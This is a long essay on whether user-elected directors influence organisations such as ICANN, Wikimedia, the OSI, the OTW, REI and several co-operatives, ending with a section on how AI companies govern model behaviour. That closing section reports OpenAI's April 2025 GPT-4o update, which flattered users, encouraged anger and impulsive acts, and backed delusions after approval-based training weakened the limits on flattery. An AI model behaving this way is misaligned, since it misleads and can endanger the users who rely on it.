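At-Large has had one voting director on ICANN's board since 2010. The fifteen members of the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC) and the chairs of five regional organisations choose that director. According to ICANN's *At-Large Board Member Selection Home*, Justine Chew was due to succeed León Felipe Sánchez Ambía on 22 October 2026 for a three-year term. Chew is a Malaysian lawyer who had worked in ICANN's policy groups since 2012 and was a vice-chair of ALAC at the time of the vote. An evaluation committee met fifteen times and interviewed each of the four applicants for 45 minutes, and all four reached the ballot.

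This process favours people who already understand ICANN, so the winner should be harder for staff to mislead than a newcomer. But it does not show that internet users support the winner, and the At-Large director has only one of the board's sixteen votes. If everyone votes, a motion needs nine votes, so that director decides the result only when exactly eight of the other fifteen are in favour.

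At-Large has asked for a second seat. In their 2017 review, Mackenzie and colleagues were unconvinced but open to the idea. They thought At-Large had improved how it prepared advice but focused on internal procedure at the expense of giving that advice. A second director would not fix that, but two directors could propose and second a motion without help. ICANN's minutes show that two of Mueller-Maguhn's proposals on At-Large failed at the March 2002 meeting in Accra because nobody seconded them.

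### The proposed sale of .org

The proposed sale of the .org registry in 2019 and 2020 is a good test of ALAC's influence, because ALAC took a clear position and the board later published a long explanation of its decision. Many charities and other nonprofits use .org addresses. When VeriSign gave up the domain, ICANN awarded it to the Internet Society, which set up a nonprofit, Public Interest Registry (PIR), to run it. In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. The Internet Society would get a $1 billion endowment, and PIR would become a for-profit company with $360 million of debt. The sale required ICANN's consent, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold under its contract with PIR.

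ALAC (2020) advised the board on 31 January to approve the sale only if the .org contract changed, and to be ready to block it otherwise. Its eight recommendations included:

- the registry would have to be a charity or a certified "benefit corporation", a company with social as well as financial aims
- nonprofits would hold a third of the seats on its board, and ALAC would choose one member
- customers would get six months' notice of price rises and could renew for twenty years at the old price
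- the registry's bylaws would commit it to free speech and to resisting political demands to take sites down

On 30 April the board refused consent to the sale, which users' representatives had told it to be prepared to block. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) gives little support for crediting them with the decision. The explanation discusses the debt, the loss of nonprofit status, Ethos's lack of experience and a letter from California's attorney general, who had urged ICANN to reject the sale. It does not discuss ALAC's advice by name.

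The board also rejected the kind of remedy ALAC preferred, which was to write protections for users into the contract and have ICANN enforce them. PIR and Ethos had offered contractual promises, including limits on price rises and a council with a veto over some policies. The board replied that ICANN should not have to be the body holding PIR to account for its community. The board might have found ALAC's conditions more acceptable because they were stricter than PIR's offer, but its reasoning counts against both.

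Others had a better claim to have stopped the sale. Domain Incite's *ICANN's .org decision was NOT unanimous, and it was made in secret* gives the most credit to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), acting through the attorney general. Nonprofit Quarterly (2020) credited both the attorney general and pressure from stakeholders. ICANN received more than 30 letters, and protesters delivered a petition to its Los Angeles offices. ALAC's advice presumably added to the pressure, but the board would very probably have refused consent without that advice.

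Two directors voted against the refusal, a third opposed letting PIR apply again, and a fourth abstained. ICANN's nominating committee had chosen all four. Sánchez, the At-Large director at the time, was not one of them and so seems to have voted with a large majority that did not need the extra vote. Sánchez may have had more influence in the board's roughly 30 briefings on the sale, but ICANN published no account of who argued for what. Domain Incite thought the board had in effect decided at an earlier, unlisted session.

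One of the dissenters, Avri Doria, did explain her vote in a statement that ICANN published in May. She argued that PIR and Ethos had met the contract's conditions and offered more than it required (Murphy, 2020, *ICANN dissenter explains why she wanted .org sale approved*). An At-Large director could do the same after a contested vote, so users would know how their seat had been used.

At-Large also had an awkward connection to the seller. The Internet Society stood to gain $1 billion from the sale, and its chapters had made up a third of At-Large's member groups at the time of the 2017 review. There is no evidence that the chapters softened ALAC's advice, but many .org users wanted the sale stopped and could reasonably have wondered why their representatives were asking for conditions instead.

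### Wikimedia's trustees and the Movement Charter

The summer 2024 vote on Wikimedia's Movement Charter tested whether trustees chosen by editors do what editors want. The charter would have created a Global Council to take over some decisions about money, technology and support for Wikimedia's organisations. A volunteer committee had drafted it with considerable help from the foundation. Individual editors, affiliates and the foundation's board voted on it, and the board could reject it regardless of the other results.

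The trustees voted on 8 July not to ratify the charter. In *Wikimedia Foundation Board resolution and vote on the proposed Movement Charter*, the board's chair, Tymkiv, explained that the internet had changed since the strategy process began in 2018. Generative AI and new regulation had created risks, and the movement's income was growing more slowly. The board liked some of the charter's aims but preferred to test them through three joint experiments, one in each of the council's proposed areas of work.

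Majorities of both editors and affiliates supported the charter. Of the individual voters who took a side, 1,710 (73%) voted for it and 623 against. Among affiliates, 93 (84%) voted for it and 18 against. Turnout among individuals was low, at 2,451 voters by Tymkiv's count, but both groups reached their quorum.

Victoria Doronina and Lorenzo Losa, who held community seats, supported the board's refusal. The board voted before anyone had published the count, so they did not knowingly defy the result. But Tymkiv promised the results by 24 July, about two weeks later, and said they would help to shape the experiments. The board could have waited, and two weeks would have been a short delay for a trustee who wanted to follow the electorate.

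If all six community trustees had supported the charter and the other six had opposed it, neither a motion to ratify nor a motion to refuse would have reached seven votes. The charter would still not have taken effect, but the board would have had to negotiate or explain a deadlock instead of announcing a refusal. The community trustees who voted to refuse therefore helped make the refusal possible, but their votes alone could not have brought the charter into force.

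This is good evidence that trustees in community seats do not simply carry out their voters' wishes, and the law does not require them to. These trustees may have thought the charter would tie the foundation to a costly and untested council. The re-election of Doronina and Losa later that year does not prove that editors had changed their minds about the charter, since people choose trustees for many reasons.

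Some editors concluded that the community had too little power. Kolbe and colleagues quote Christophe Henner, a former trustee, who argued that the foundation and the communities are two centres that do not share power, and that the imbalance creates constant tension. The elected seats were meant to be one way of sharing power. In the charter vote, the board had to deal with the dispute between editors and the foundation, and at least two of the trustees chosen by editors sided with the foundation.

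Trustees have praised community seats in general more readily than they have credited them with particular decisions. Jimmy Wales, for example, said during a 2020 debate over new bylaws that several crises had convinced him of the need for more community control. The board softened the bylaws after the debate, but Wales held the founder's seat and many editors had also objected, so the change is not clear evidence of elected members' influence. James Heilman's questions about the Knowledge Engine are a better example, although they were only one of several pressures on the executive director who resigned.

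### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) adopted version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition sets out what the makers of an AI system must release so that others can use, study, modify and share it. They must provide the model's parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the code used to train and run it. They must also describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system, but they don't have to release the data itself.

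This exception caused most of the dispute. Critics argued that nobody can properly study or modify a model without its training data. The OSI answered that developers often cannot lawfully share their data, as with medical records, and that very few systems would qualify under a stricter rule.

The OSI's board is a likely place for voters' choices to protect users from an unpopular policy, if they can anywhere. Voters recommend eight of its directors, and the board picks the other four, who would need support from at least three of the eight to pass anything. The definition therefore could not have won a majority of a full board without some support from directors whom voters had recommended. One of those directors, Carlo Piana, had helped to write it.

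Without those eight seats, the OSI would probably have adopted much the same definition, because its staff led the drafting and had spent two years on it. There is no sign that the directors voters chose blocked or substantially changed it. They may have done so in private, but this is hard to find out because directors promise to support board decisions publicly. The chair, Tracy Hinds, told Open Source Watch in 2025 that the board agreement containing this promise had existed in its current form for five years, so it applied when the board adopted the definition.

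Affiliates chose Piana again in 2025, but the vote is weak evidence that they accepted the definition or did not mind it much, because the OSI had excluded Bradley Kuhn, the affiliate candidate who was campaigning to repeal it.

Members of the Python Software Foundation elect all of its directors. In October 2025, the board unanimously withdrew an application for a $1.5 million US government grant for security work, because the terms would have prevented the foundation from running programmes that promote diversity. Directors who answer to members may find it easier to turn down such a large sum on principle. But the grant had not been an election issue, and an appointed board with the same commitments might have done the same, so the decision is only weak evidence that electing directors made a difference.

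### What users won without a seat

Wikipedia's editors stopped the foundation's plan for AI-written article summaries in 2025 without using the board. In June, staff announced a two-week trial in which editors could moderate the summaries. The response on Wikipedia's discussion pages was overwhelmingly hostile. Many editors feared that errors would damage the encyclopaedia's reputation, and others pointed out that articles already begin with a summary written by people. The foundation paused the test within days.

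The evidence that users changed this decision is much stronger than for most of the board votes above. The foundation announced a plan, editors objected, and the foundation stopped it without any trustee having to propose a motion. Editors had this power mainly because Wikipedia depends on their unpaid work, and the foundation risked losing some of them if it ignored several hundred angry contributors. Readers had no comparable way to influence the foundation.

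The dispute came up again in the trustee selection that autumn. In a campaign video that showed the discussion of the summaries on screen, Lane Rasberry warned that the foundation was proposing to replace some human-written article text with AI-written text. Commenters on Kolbe and colleagues' article disagreed about whether the warning was fair. One complained that people had used it to justify removing Rasberry from the ballot, although many editors had understood the plan the same way. Another replied that the summaries would have been added to articles without replacing any of their text. Although editors could halt the test by protesting, they had no chance to vote for a candidate who had raised it in the campaign.

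Protest has also worked elsewhere. Facebook restored its old terms of service in 2009 after users organised against the new ones, and the campaign over .org had help from a state attorney general. In both cases, users could see what the organisation planned and had time to object.

Mueller-Maguhn's amendments were different because few people would sign a petition about which financial details ICANN must publish, and it is hard to negotiate the wording of a bylaw through protest. An elected director can negotiate that wording because he is in the room when the board settles the text. The evidence so far suggests that elected members have influenced little-noticed details more than decisions that had already caused an outcry.

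### Worker-elected directors in Germany

None of these cases has a proper control group. Nobody can observe ICANN's board in 2001 without its five elected directors, and organisations that create user seats probably differ from those that don't. The best measured comparison comes from companies whose workers elect part of the board, which Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021).

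German stock corporations have a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. For decades the law gave workers a third of the board's seats in most of these corporations, including small ones. In August 1994 a reform ended the requirement for newly incorporated companies with fewer than 500 employees, but existing companies of that size had to keep their worker directors.

The economists compared companies incorporated shortly before the change with those incorporated shortly after. The date of incorporation determined whether a company had worker directors, so owners had not made that choice based on how well the company was doing. Companies founded at different times could still differ for other reasons, such as the state of the economy, so the economists checked for this by making the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed.

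The study found that companies with worker directors had more capital, both in total and per worker. Many economists would have expected worker directors to reduce investment, because owners have less reason to build a new factory if workers can use their power to demand a larger share of its profits. Companies with worker directors also outsourced less and employed a somewhat more skilled workforce. Worker directors did not raise wages relative to those at other firms, and they had no clear effect on profits, debt or the cost of borrowing.

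The result is relevant to user seats because worker directors were a permanent minority. Shareholders' representatives held two-thirds of the seats, so by the voting-power calculation used earlier for ICANN, the worker directors had no power if the shareholders' side voted together. Yet companies with worker directors behaved differently from those without them. The economists suggest that the seats gave workers and owners a regular way to exchange information and bargain over investment. This explanation fits the findings, but the study measured what the companies did, not what directors said to each other.

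There are good reasons to doubt that directors elected by users would have the same effect. Workers see the company from the inside every day and can tell a director when a manager's account is wrong. Many German workers also have unions and works councils (elected bodies that represent staff in the workplace), which can brief and train their directors. A user of a website usually sees only the finished product. Auerbach had to sue ICANN to see its accounts, and most of the people who elected him could not have helped him interpret them.

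Workers and owners also share an interest in investment, because a company that buys new machines is more likely to keep its staff. Users often want things that cost the organisation money, such as lower prices or stricter privacy, and different users want different things. They can also leave more easily than an employee can change jobs, so they have less reason to spend years learning how a board works. Wikipedia's editors resemble workers more closely than ordinary users do, because they work on the encyclopaedia, know its faults and would lose something they value if it declined.

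The German seats were also more secure because the law required them. A supervisory board could not pause the next election or take away the worker directors' seats. Owners therefore had to deal with workers' representatives for as long as the company kept its legal form, which gave both sides a reason to build a working relationship. ICANN's five elected directors had two years, and for the last eight months they knew the board was moving away from direct elections.

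## Organisations whose users elect the whole board

When users elect the whole board, directors don't have to win over appointed colleagues, and no appointed majority can abolish their seats. ICANN's five elected directors faced both problems. Members of the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), which runs Archive of Our Own, elect every director. In 2015 they ended up with an entirely new board, though the election filled only two seats.

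### The OTW's 2015 election

Membership of the OTW cost $10 in 2015, and roughly 8,000 fans had paid it, according to The Daily Dot. That year's election was the first contested one since 2011, according to Fanlore's *2015 OTW Board Election*, the fullest account of the dispute. Fanlore is a wiki that the OTW runs and fans edit. Its *Organization for Transformative Works/Board of Directors* records that two directors resigned in 2014 and that the board left one of their seats empty.

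In earlier years, people who gave money during the October fundraising drive could vote a couple of weeks later. In 2015, the deadline to qualify as a voter fell just before the drive. One fan wondered whether the board wanted a smaller electorate, while another attributed the timing to poor coordination.

Eight people stood for two seats. In September the board, whose directors all owed their seats to the same system of elections, ruled that one candidate, the former director Nikisha Sanders, was ineligible because she had resigned as treasurer and no longer counted as staff. Sanders replied that she still had a post on the membership committee, and said the board had in effect dismissed her as treasurer. The board also told the Elections Committee, which ran the vote, what announcement to post. Five candidates condemned the decision in an open letter, and another withdrew.

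Matty Bowers and Atiya Hakeem won the Organization for Transformative Works' 2015 board election. Andrea Horbinski, a sitting director, came last of the six remaining candidates, but on 22 November the board appointed Horbinski to the seat that had been empty since 2014. Four directors, including Horbinski, voted in favour, one abstained and one was absent, according to the organisation's *2015 election news* (2015). In that post the Elections Committee revealed the candidates' finishing order and asked the board to appoint Alex Tischer, who had come third. It noted that in 2010 a vacant seat had gone to the next-placed candidate.

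Some members feared that the old directors would remove the winners. In August the board had voted to let two-thirds of the directors in office dismiss a colleague without cause. Three of the old directors were apparently due to stay, and a second of the seven seats was vacant. With Horbinski they would have had four votes out of six, exactly two-thirds. They would have fallen short if the seat had stayed empty, with three out of five, or if Tischer had taken it, with three out of six. There is no evidence that they planned to remove anyone, but the choice of appointee mattered as much as members thought.

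Members and volunteers protested in the chat room where the board was meeting, and within four hours all the directors had announced that they would resign. A former director who posts as fairestcat later said the board had wanted somebody experienced, because after so many resignations nobody on the 2016 board would have joined before 2015. Fairestcat also said the Elections Committee had not told the board who came last, and had broken its duty of confidentiality by announcing who did. The motive is plausible, but the board had left the seat empty for a year and could have included it in the election it had just held.

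Bowers and Hakeem considered holding another election, but the volunteers who would have run it had just finished a difficult one. They appointed the three runners-up instead and left two seats empty until 2016. All five new directors had signed the letter condemning Sanders's removal.

Most of this change came from the protest rather than the vote count. Like Wikipedia's editors, the OTW's volunteers had power whether or not they could vote. The election still helped them because the board had clearly gone against a published result, and two people with an undisputed right to their seats were ready to take over.

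### What changed afterwards

Bowers and Hakeem assured users that the archive and the OTW's other projects were operating normally. There seems to be no record that the new board changed the archive itself. The reported improvements were in how the organisation treated its volunteers. One volunteer, who had asked the OTW's legal committee how members could hold the old board to account, said in 2019 that things had been much better since the resignations. Fairestcat remembered the staff revolting because the board tried to spend money, and someone replied that the OTW had since managed to pay its bills on time. These recollections come from people on opposite sides of a bitter argument, so they are weak evidence of how well either board managed the organisation.

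The custom for filling vacancies recovered. When a director stepped down on the day of the 2021 results, the third-placed candidate got the seat, according to Fanlore's *2021 OTW Board Election*. When another director resigned in April 2025 with a few months left to serve, the board kept the seat open for that year's voters to fill (Organization for Transformative Works, 2025). Turnout also rose, from about 8% in 2015 to above 20% in both 2020 and 2021.

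The Organization for Transformative Works does not publish how many votes each candidate received, and it normally keeps secret who came last. It wants new directors to work together as equals and doesn't want to discourage losing candidates from standing again. But under this policy, members in 2015 might never have learned that the board had appointed the candidate who came last.

Arguments over how the OTW was run broke out again in 2023, during a campaign called End OTW Racism. The volunteer who praised the changes after 2015 thought the best protection was to ensure every election had enough candidates, and had stood in 2016 partly for that reason. In 2026 only three candidates stood for four seats, so members had no choice between candidates despite their legal power to elect the whole board.

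### Co-operatives owned by sellers

In a seller-owned co-operative, members depend on the platform for income, so they have more reason to follow its affairs than most website users do.

Stocksy United is a Canadian co-operative that sells stock photographs and video. Each of its three classes of member elects its own directors, and every member has one vote at general meetings. The table combines the co-operative's rules with the membership figures it gave for January 2026.

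| Class | Members | Most directors it may elect |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers | 4 | 5 |
| Staff | 48 | 2 |
| Artists | About 1,850 | 2 |

Members elect the whole board, but artists, who are about 97% of the membership, can hold at most two of its nine seats. All four advisers serve as directors, so they outnumber the artists' directors by two to one. The board also sets qualifications for artists who want to stand and checks whether they meet them. The rules do not require this check for candidates from the other two classes.

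Artists have more say through votes on policy. Any member can post an idea online, and the others have at least a week to vote on whether to pursue it. The board then decides whether the idea is feasible, a committee of directors and artists drafts a resolution, and members vote again. Turnout in these votes was 36% to 40%, according to Shareable's *Platform consensus*, an article that Stocksy sponsored and helped to edit. The board has sometimes declined ideas, posting its reasons on the members' forum.

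The clearest result of a member vote at Stocksy was the end of its 1,000-person limit on membership. Existing artists agreed to drop the limit even though newcomers would compete with them for sales. The board proposed the change, so the vote is evidence that artists could have stopped the expansion, not that they started it. Stocksy has since nearly doubled in size. It took in $10.7 million in 2016 and paid $4.9 million of that to artists, so sharing control among three classes did not prevent it from building a real business.

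The Drivers Cooperative, a ride-hailing company in New York, did much worse. Its founders raised about $3 million from lenders, charities and more than 1,000 small investors to compete with Uber and Lyft. They set up two boards. Drivers elected the Driver Board, which an interview published by Fifty by Fifty (2022) described as a jury of peers that heard customers' complaints against drivers. Uber, by contrast, could cut off a driver by algorithm. But a separate Board of Directors, whose members represented drivers, staff and independent directors, controlled the budget and had the final say.

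The difference mattered once some staff and Driver Board members lost confidence in Erik Forman, a founder and the company's president. Staff wrote to the directors asking them to transfer management from the two remaining founders to staff (The Drivers Cooperative, 2022). The technology team resigned soon afterwards. In May 2023, sixteen members of the Driver Board wrote that Forman should go, alleging that he had spent $2.4 million in loans and $800,000 in grants without proper oversight and that the company was losing $50,000 a month. *The Rise and Fall of NYC's Driver-Owned Ride-Share* (Khafagy, 2024) reports that the directors called the claim about losses completely false.

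The letter had no effect because the Driver Board could only advise on such matters. One of its former members said Forman had refused to show it the accounts, while Forman said any member could see them. The two boards then discussed merging, which would have given drivers more control. In December 2023 the directors ended the talks, declared a 90-day state of emergency and extended two of their own terms by three years. Khafagy found nothing in the bylaws that provided for this, and the promised elections had not taken place by the following September. Forman had stepped down as president by then, but the directors, not the drivers' representatives, controlled the succession.

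The Driver Board's best-documented vote was to accept the resignation of a member who later regretted resigning. The drivers' elected representatives had so little power that the pandemic, weak software and a promise to pay drivers $30 an hour explain the co-operative's troubles better than democracy does. By its own figures, the co-operative paid drivers about $9 million for trips between February 2022 and November 2023, plus $225,000 to bring their earnings up to the promised rate. It survived by shifting to transport for people with disabilities. In July 2024 its pay rates were about 10% above the city's minimum for Uber and Lyft drivers, according to *Innovator Update* (John, 2024), which one of the co-operative's funders published.

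Resonate, a music streaming co-operative, planned to give 45% of its profits to artists, 35% to listeners and 20% to staff, and to involve all three groups in decisions, according to YES! Magazine's *Bye, Spotify*. Fair rules did not guarantee funding: an undated page, Ecosyste.ms' *Resonate Co-op*, shows that it had raised €9,198 towards a goal of €20,000. No major decision at Resonate seems to have a documented link to a member vote, so it offers little evidence about elected boards.

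Subvert, a newer music co-operative, gives three board seats to artists and two each to record labels, supporters and workers, according to its *Governance decision making*. No class has a majority, but artists and labels together hold five of the nine seats, so the people who sell music can outvote everyone else if they agree. Members also vote directly on any sale of the co-operative and on changes to the bylaws, so the board cannot abolish its elected seats on its own, as ICANN's board did.

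### REI's members reject the only candidates

REI, an American outdoor retailer, belongs to its customers. It has about 25 million members, and those who joined or spent at least $10 in the previous year can vote. They elect nine directors for three-year terms, and the chief executive holds a tenth seat. The elections are binding, but the board chooses who appears on the ballot.

REI members could once petition to put a candidate on the ballot. Since bylaw changes in the early 2000s, they can only apply to the board's nominating committee, which usually picks one candidate for each seat. Members then vote for that person or "withhold" their vote. The board has therefore turned an open election into a vote to approve its own choices, though the result is still binding.

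In 2025 a union representing workers at 11 REI stores backed two outside candidates, Tefere Gebre of Greenpeace USA and Shemona Moreno, a climate campaigner from Seattle. More than 10,000 members supported their nominations, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *REI Co-op Members Back Workers, Reject Board-Imposed Candidate Slate*. The board left both off the ballot and nominated three people for three seats. The union asked members to withhold their votes. Many members were also angry that REI had endorsed Donald Trump's choice for interior secretary, although it had withdrawn the endorsement.

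Members rejected all three candidates, including two sitting directors. REI did not publish the count. *REI Co-op members reject company board picks after union campaign* (Sanford, 2025) reports that the union knew of more than 115,000 members who had voted through a link on the union's website. That would be under half a percent of the membership but well above the 65,500 who voted in 2019, the last year for which REI released a total.

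The board's chair defended its selection of candidates in *REI Co-op Board of Directors Announces 2025 Election Results* (Carr, 2025), saying that directors need experience running businesses of a similar size to REI, which has sales of $3.6 billion. This is a fair requirement for some directors, but it is harder to see why all nine should meet it, especially since REI lost $311 million in 2023 and $156 million in 2024 under directors whom the board had selected this way (Shop-Eat-Surf-Outdoor, *REI CEO Addresses Co-op’s Challenges and Opportunities at Annual Meeting*, 2025).

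The vote passes the first test of accomplishment, because two directors lost seats they would otherwise have kept. But under REI's bylaws, the remaining directors fill any seat that members leave vacant, so members could reject the board's candidates but could not elect their own. The board did promise not to appoint the three people voters had rejected.

In July, two months after the vote, REI and the union agreed on a national structure for negotiating contracts. The vote may well have helped, since the union had used it to pressure the company, but the two sides had other reasons to talk. Under the deal, the union agreed to stop commenting publicly on board elections for a time. In early 2026 the board again put up three candidates for three seats, and this time all three won. REI again gave no vote totals and ended the annual meeting in under ten minutes without taking questions, according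 to KNKX's *REI Union rejects contract proposal as co-op elects new board members* (2026). On the same day, nearly 99% of the unionised workers who voted rejected a proposed contract. The 2025 opposition had evidently depended on the union, and members had no organisation of their own to continue it.

Other members had already tried to change the rules. The petition *Democratic control of REI Co-op matters* proposed reserving a board seat for somebody the nominating committee had not chosen. It relied on a bylaw that lets members put initiatives to a vote, but only if the board considers the subject appropriate. Even a successful initiative might not have bound the board, because under REI's 2022 bylaws, member votes leave the board's "ultimate authority" intact unless state law requires otherwise.

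### Hansmann on the cost of deciding together

In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), the Yale law professor Henry Hansmann gave a reason to expect such trouble. A firm may take advantage of its investors, customers, suppliers or workers. Owning the firm protects a group against this, but ownership has its own costs, including those of supervising managers, bearing financial risk and making decisions together. Hansmann expected firms to end up with whichever owners made the combined costs of exploitation and ownership lowest.

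*Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006) describes two problems with having owners make decisions together. Owners spend time learning about the issues, arguing and forming coalitions. They may also still make a bad choice, for example because a well-informed minority controls the agenda. Both problems tend to get worse as the owners' interests diverge.

A majority can make a bad choice even when everyone understands the issue. If a proposal would earn three of five members $10 each and cost the other two $50 each, it passes by three votes to two, and the group loses $70 overall. The majority cannot make this mistake when all five members expect to gain or lose about the same amount.

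Hansmann's evidence comes mostly from which kinds of firms exist. Farmers' marketing co-operatives typically handle a single crop, although selling several would spread their risk. Some leading law firms used to divide profits among partners strictly by age, apparently to avoid arguments over who deserved more. Shops that share a brand often own the central company together, but fast-food restaurants rarely do. Hansmann thinks this is because a fast-food chain has to expel outlets that let standards slip, and co-owners find it hard to do that to each other. He acknowledges that systematic data on mixed ownership is lacking, and that it isn't clear whether firms lose more from the arguing or from the bad decisions.

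His theory also contains a good argument for letting users vote. An ordinary company pays most attention to customers who are close to leaving and can ignore those who would stay anyway. *The ownership of firms* (2018) explains, in a summary of the book, that a majority vote instead favours members in the middle of the range of opinion, who are likely to be closer to the average. This difference matters most for people who cannot easily leave, such as a writer with ten years of stories and comments on one archive.

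The cases fit the theory unevenly. At the OTW, members share a hobby and have no profits to divide, so Hansmann would expect them to make decisions fairly easily. Its worst conflict came from a dispute between directors and volunteers over how to run the organisation, rather than from voters wanting different things. Drivers, engineers and investors at The Drivers Cooperative did have different interests, and Forman blamed a class divide between drivers and technical staff. But the drivers' main complaint was that they could not make decisions, rather than that decisions were made badly.

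Stocksy has three different groups on its board and keeps their disagreements manageable by giving advisers the largest block of seats, giving every artist an equal vote, and choosing which artists to admit. These arrangements somewhat reduce the artists' control, and they make Stocksy a weaker counterexample to Hansmann's argument than its mixed board suggests. REI's directors avoided contested elections by controlling the ballot, and members expressed their disagreement through a protest vote instead. Hansmann's argument therefore seems more useful for explaining why co-operatives restrict their members' choices than for predicting which of them will fail.

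### The co-operative movement's reply

Supporters of co-operatives answer that REI's trouble came from taking power away from members. More than 40 co-operatives signed a petition accusing REI of betraying co-operative values, and some critics accused it of "co-op washing", or calling itself a co-operative without operating as one. Nonprofit Quarterly concluded that members can organise to win back control. REI's members used the one power they had left in 2025, but the following year's uncontested election suggests that they had not won back much control.

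The movement also disputes that disagreement is mainly harmful. Holly Clark, an artist who sat on Stocksy's board, argued that members with different jobs and backgrounds notice problems that managers miss, and that dissent helps to solve them. The more theoretical *When Should Control Be Shared?* accepts that owners with different interests are more prone to deadlock, but rejects Hansmann's conclusion that this explains why a single group usually owns a firm.

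Clark's argument is reasonable, since the drawbacks of debate are easier to see than the mistakes it prevents. It would be more convincing with examples of members stopping a bad decision or starting a good one. The best-documented vote at Stocksy approved something the board already wanted. The movement has a stronger case that critics should not count REI or The Drivers Cooperative as failures of user control. REI's customers could not nominate a director, and New York's drivers could not remove a president, so neither group had the control that Hansmann thought would be costly.

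## User seats over the behaviour of AI models

Users do not elect any board members at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or at Anthropic, which makes Claude. At Google and Meta, as at most public companies, shareholders elect the directors. Users of AI models have still changed how the models behave, mostly by complaining in large numbers and occasionally by answering a company's survey.

### Who controls model behaviour now

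Company staff make most of the decisions. They write a document describing the behaviour they want, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution, and then train the model to follow it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's training process. Staff start with a model that has already learned from a large body of data and train it on examples of ideal answers. They then have it answer many prompts, score the answers, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. Staff can therefore change a model's personality by giving one signal more weight, without editing the document.

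The boards above these staff answer to foundations, founders, trustees and investors. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of the company OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It can also halt the release of a model, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that has monitored OpenAI's restructuring. Recent additions to the two boards have come from finance and AI research. Dina (2026) reported the July appointments of David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training method described above, and put him on its Safety and Security Committee.

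Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock, none of them for users.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the other directors |
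| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| A | Public investors and others | General shareholder matters, with one vote per share |
| N | Mostly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic. When Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had become a trustee, it said the trust exists partly as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, according to Anthropic, so the trust works much like a self-perpetuating board.

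The trust's power has practical limits. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, that the trust could fill four of the seven board seats but had left one vacant. Its directors therefore held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the later filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A user seat added to this structure would be at least as easy to overrule unless the charter gave it more protection than the trust has.

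The seat's influence would also depend on where it was placed. A user-elected director of Anthropic or OpenAI would have about as little involvement in the wording of the model's rules as a Wikimedia trustee has in the design of a software feature. A user-elected trustee at Anthropic would help choose directors but would not sit on the board. A user-elected member of OpenAI's safety committee would be closer to decisions about releases, but many complaints about model behaviour have little to do with the dangers such a committee mainly considers.

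### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it would support even delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the update had gone wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

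The reports presumably helped get the update withdrawn so quickly, but users' approval had helped cause the problem. OpenAI explained that the update had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the company thought that this signal and several other changes had together weakened the main signal limiting flattery. OpenAI had also tried the model on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response.

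This is a warning against measuring good behaviour by how much users like it. It is weaker evidence against elections, because a user presses a button in a second to judge one answer, while a voter can hear from critics and think about the model's behaviour over months. Still, candidates for a user seat would also compete for approval, and some might find it easier to promise a warmer model than a more candid one.

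OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. An elected director could have checked later whether OpenAI followed through, but would probably not have stopped the update, because such routine updates would seldom reach a board. OpenAI had expected this one to be so subtle that it did not announce it.

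### The campaign to restore GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Some protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought the old model back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around the change. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or similar tasks. Among posts that complained about losing a choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, such as consent or having a voice, compared with 14.9% of the other posts. Some of the protesters evidently wanted a say in such decisions as well as their old model back. But the posts came from only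 381 accounts, and nobody knows how well those users represented everyone who had lost access.

The reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in about two weeks because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). It said feedback from the previous summer had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to more controls over warmth and tone.

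*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examined 61,846 posts made by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that the campaign was busiest around the retirement in February. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. These are shares of posts rather than people, and the average account posted about ten times. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort the posts into categories.

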